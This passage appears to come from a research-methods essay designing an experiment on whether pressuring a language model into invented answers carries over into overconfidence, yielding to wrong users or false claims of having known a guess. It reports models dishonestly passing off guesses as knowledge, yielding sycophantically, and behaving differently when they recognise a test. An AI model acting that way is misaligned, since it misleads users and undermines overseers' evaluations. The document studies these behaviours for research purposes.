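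The neutral "OK" matters because "great, thanks" would express some approval, which would reduce the difference between the forced and confirmed groups.

All the conversations should be about equally long, with harmless requests replacing the turns where the model would otherwise have argued or guessed. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) describes how to compare numerical representations of question-answer pairs so that each question in such a conversation follows naturally from the last.

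Experiments should word the demand in several ways. With only one wording, they would measure the effect of that sentence as much as the effect of pressure. Dutta and colleagues compared their usual way of contradicting a model with 12 alternatives written by two people. On average, the three models adopted a false answer 13 to 29 percentage points less often with the alternatives. For one model, individual alternatives ranged from 22 points less effective than the usual wording to 8 points more effective.

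### Four routes from pressure to test

Each finished conversation can then supply material for four routes, which makes 20 combinations of group and route.

One way to test for carry-over is to ask the test questions in the same conversation, right after the pressured answer, so the model can see everything it wrote. A second version could hide the invented answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers about latitudes. Comparing the two would show how much of any effect depends on the model seeing that answer.

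In the saved-summary route, the model writes a note about the conversation, and a new conversation starts with only that note. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory software that turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident statement with a date attached. All five models in the study then carried a wrong memory confidently through later steps. The researcher should therefore examine the notes before the answers and record whether each note keeps the invented date, the model's doubts and the user's demand. *HaluMem* (2025) supplies annotated conversations for testing whether memory software makes an error when extracting a fact or updating one. They mostly concern facts about the user, so the researcher would have to annotate the inventions separately.

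An agent that fails after reading its own notes might have failed anyway. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied an agent that wrote notes on its failures in simulated household tasks. In 16 tasks, its notes had become repetitive, and none of the 121 notes named the object that the task was about. When the researchers wiped the notes before every attempt, the agent solved two of these tasks on the first try. With the notes, those two had taken seven and eight tries. It still failed the other 14, so the notes can't fully explain those failures. In the birthday experiment, the groups that aren't forced to answer also need notes written by the same software.

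In the cleared-context route, the test takes place in a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier one. Every group then has the same model weights and input text, so no effect should appear. A difference beyond chance would mean that information had passed between conversations, for example through a memory feature left on, or that the test conditions had changed.

Small changes in how a model is run can change its scores considerably. When Dutta and colleagues replayed 46 saved conversations after correcting how they ran the requests, Llama 3.2 3B got 16 questions right instead of 7. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The researcher should therefore run all the groups mixed together on one server, rather than one group this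 week and another the next.

To test for carry-over through fine-tuning, the researcher trains a separate copy of the model on each group's transcripts and tests each copy in fresh conversations. The training examples should match in number and length across groups. The researcher could also train one copy on forced transcripts that include the demand and another on the same replies without it. This comparison matters because Grant and colleagues found that including a request for unwanted behavior in the training data limited how far the behavior spread.

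Choosing a control is harder in this route. Transcripts from the group that was free to abstain contain many replies of "I don't know", so training on them may make a model more cautious. A gap between that copy and the forced copy could therefore come from a change in either copy. Comparing both with an untrained copy helps to show which one changed, but it isn't sufficient, because fine-tuning can have side effects. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points. The copy trained on withdrawn questions helps with this because it would show some of these side effects without having practised guessing or abstaining.

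Kaplan also varied the share of harmful advice in the training data while keeping the questions and the number of examples the same. A researcher could vary the share of forced transcripts in the same way, using 25%, 50% and 100%. If the effect grows with the share, it is harder to attribute to chance.

If the model can reason before answering, the researcher should test it with reasoning both on and off. With reasoning off, Kaplan's trained model chose self-interested answers about 30 points more often than the control when three quarters of the medical advice was harmful. With reasoning on, the gap was only about 1 point. The training had changed the model, but reasoning kept nearly all of the change out of its answers. Testing a reasoning model only at its usual settings could miss a habit of guessing for the same reason.

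### Questions and measures after the pressure ends

In every group, the test begins with the same message from the user, saying that the form is finished, that a date is no longer needed, and that "I don't know" is a perfectly good answer. The user then asks three kinds of question. Some repeat the original item by asking when the computer scientist was born. Some are related to it, such as asking for her star sign, which the model would give as Cancer if it still relies on 3 July. The rest are unrelated and include both facts the model knows and facts it doesn't.

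Each test question should go to its own copy of the saved conversation, as in Dutta and colleagues' protocol, so that no test answer can influence another. The questions must also be worded identically across the routes. In some of their earlier comparisons, the question was worded differently in the new conversation than in the old one, which made it hard to tell what had caused the recovery.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Questions |
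|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Share of invented answers that the model gives again | Same |
| Abstention | Share of questions the model declines when free to do so | All |
| Brier score and ECE | Confidence compared with whether the answer is right | All |
| Discrimination | AUROC of the model's confidence | Unrelated |
| Yielding | Share of right answers dropped when a user insists on a wrong one | Unrelated |
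| Report of guessing | Whether the model correctly separates guesses from answers it knew | Same, plus known facts |

Researchers should measure calibration and discrimination on every question, but a model can't give its confidence in an answer it declined to give. They therefore have to ask it for a best guess, which is itself a mild form of pressure. For that reason, they should ask in different copies of the conversation from the ones they use to measure abstention. They should also make the same request in every group, so that any effect is likely to cancel out when they compare the groups.

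Covering every question also avoids a distortion in the ECE, which is above zero by chance even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 1,000 answers sorted into 11 equal-sized bins, as in Sahoo, such a model would have an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.04 at moderate accuracy. The ECE would be higher with fewer answers, so if the forced group answered more questions than the others, it could look better calibrated for this reason alone.

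The researcher should measure confidence both by asking the model for a percentage and by checking how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated. If a model answers 3 July with 90% confidence but gives other dates in most attempts, its stated confidence is too high.

To test self-knowledge, the user asks whether the model knew the answer when it gave it or made it up. In the original human experiment, as Riesthuis and colleagues describe it, participants said separately whether they remembered discussing a detail in the interview and whether they remembered seeing it in the film. The user could likewise ask the model whether the date appeared earlier in the conversation and, separately, whether it had known the date. It is essential to ask the same questions about facts the model did know, because otherwise a model that nearly always gives the same answer could appear accurate.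 Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B tested by Ranjan and colleagues nearly always named the user as the source. It misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 simulated conversations, but would have scored very well on a test containing only the user's words.

Half of the conversations could include a warning that some of the earlier questions had no known answer. Riesthuis and colleagues report that, in the 2008 experiment on invented events, the effect at one week came mainly from participants who had received no such warning. If a warning also removes the effect in a model, the model was probably relying on its own earlier text and can be corrected easily.

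For the yielding test, some users should be right. Otherwise a model that ignores every correction would get a perfect score.

### The estimate

The effect of pressure is the change in the forced group minus the change in a control group:

effect = (forced after − forced before) − (control after − control before)

This is called a difference-in-differences. The next table gives an example, with invented numbers for the share of unrelated questions the model answers wrongly when it is free to abstain.

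| Group (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 18% | 25% | +7 points |
| Free to abstain | 18% | 20% | +2 points |
| Estimated effect | | | +5 points |

Without the control group, the researcher would report an effect of 7 points. Two of those points are not due to pressure and might come from the length of the conversation.

Any of the other groups can serve as the control, depending on which effect is being measured. The group that is free to abstain suits the main comparison best, because it differs from the forced group only in whether the model may decline. Comparing the forced group with the group that saw the question without answering gives the combined effect of the demand and the answer.

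The researcher should name the main comparisons before collecting data. Seven measures, three kinds of question, four control groups and four routes allow up to 336 tests. If pressure had no effect, about 17 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that adjusts for multiple comparisons.

### How many questions the experiment needs

Suppose 20% of the answers are wrong in the control group after the pressure ends, and 25% in the forced group. The number of questions needed in each group is approximately:

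n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real). The result is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions per group.

That assumes the questions are independent. Ten questions from one conversation are not, because a model that becomes careless in a conversation may be careless about all of them. With m questions per conversation and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number must be multiplied by:

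1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten questions per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 2,070 per group, or 207 conversations. The five groups together need a little over 1,000 conversations, plus those that supply the copied inventions, which is a modest amount of computing for a small model.

| Error rates to tell apart | Independent questions per group | Ten per conversation, correlation 0.1 |
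|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 550 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 2,070 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 | 12,350 |

The correlation is a guess until someone measures it in a pilot, and it may be higher for conversations built from closely related questions. At 0.3, the number of questions in the middle row would be about 4,030. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

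Subtracting the "before" measurement can also add noise. If r is the correlation between a question's results before and after, subtracting multiplies the required sample size by about 2(1 − r), so it helps only when r is above 0.5. When r is 0.2, the required sample size rises from 2,070 to about 3,310. Averaging several "before" attempts reduces this noise, as does using the earlier result as a predictor in a regression.

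The researcher can manage with much less data by putting every question through all five treatments in separate conversations and comparing the results question by question. Asking each question several times also helps. In Miller's example, two models answer the same 198 questions, and increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

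A fine-tuning test needs several trained copies of the model per group, each with a different random starting point, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance. Asking more questions can't make up for having only one copy per group.

A large enough experiment is informative even if it finds no effect. With 2,070 questions per group and no difference in the final error rates, the 90% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +3 percentage points, so the researcher could rule out most effects larger than that. The researcher also needs to show that the measures would have caught a real change, for example by training an extra copy of the model on transcripts in which it falsely claims to have known the dates. If that copy doesn't get worse at reporting when it guessed, a null result in the other groups means little.

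### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the forced group's expected results, relative to the control, on unrelated questions. The last column covers the original inventions instead.

| Hypothesis | Abstention | Discrimination | Brier score and ECE | Yielding to a wrong user | Report of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Lower threshold | Lower | Same | Same | Same | Same |
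| Poorer discrimination | May be the same, but on the wrong questions | Lower | Brier score worse, ECE may be the same | Right answers dropped nearly as often as wrong ones | More mistakes in both directions |
| General dishonesty | May be lower | Lower for stated confidence, same for agreement between attempts | Worse for stated confidence | Probably higher | More false claims to have known |

A model's reports could become less accurate because it has become worse at telling what it knows from what it is guessing, or because it has become generally dishonest. In the first case, it should call some known facts guesses and some guesses known. A dishonest model would mainly claim to know things it had guessed, and you could still tell from its repeated attempts which answers it had made up.

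The results may not match any row. If the model repeats 3 July and gives Cancer as the star sign, but behaves normally on unrelated questions, it has acquired one false belief and no general fault. This result would be the closest parallel to the human experiments. If the effect also disappears when the context is cleared, the own-answer effect would explain it. The routes can give different results. For instance, pressure within a conversation might have no effect on unrelated questions, while training on forced transcripts lowers the threshold.

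### Ways the result could mislead

To avoid the selection problem in the human experiments, the researcher must compare the forced and free groups on every question assigned to them. This dilutes the effect on the original items when the model would have answered many of them anyway. GPT-5-mini, for example, answered about 37% of questions by default and 98% when told never to abstain, so the instruction changed its behavior on about 62% of them. If the demand has no effect on answers the model would have given freely, a difference of 5 points across all questions would correspond to about 8 points on the questions it answered only because of the instruction. The screening should exclude models that hardly ever abstain, because their forced and free groups would be nearly the same and the experiment couldn't work.

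A model might recognize the test and behave unusually well. Kaplan had two other models rate how much each question looked like part of a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. The effects were no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, but Kaplan couldn't rule out that recognizing the test influenced the results. The model's reasoning mentioned testing on 11% to 15% of questions in most conditions, but on 75% when the conversation contained 100 examples of harmful advice. Pressure could also raise suspicion, because few real users insist on being told the birthday of an obscure person. If only the forced group suspects a test, comparing it with the control group won't remove the effect of that suspicion. The researcher should count how often the model's reasoning mentions testing in each group, and give the user a believable reason for demanding an answer, such as a form with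 a required field.

Some of the supposedly unanswerable questions will have answers. Two researchers from Shi and colleagues' team checked a sample of their altered mathematics problems by hand and judged about 87% to be unanswerable, though their agreement with each other was only moderate. A question about an invented person may also have an answer if a real person has the same name. When a forced answer turns out to be right, the researcher should remove that question from every group, because removing it only from the forced group would leave that group with harder questions than the rest.

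The scoring can also go wrong. In the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, an automatic grader designed for short answers rejected three of one model's correct replies because they were full sentences. If pressed models tend to write longer replies, a grader like this would produce a difference between the groups even if their answers were equally accurate. Someone who doesn't know which group each reply came from should therefore check a sample by hand.
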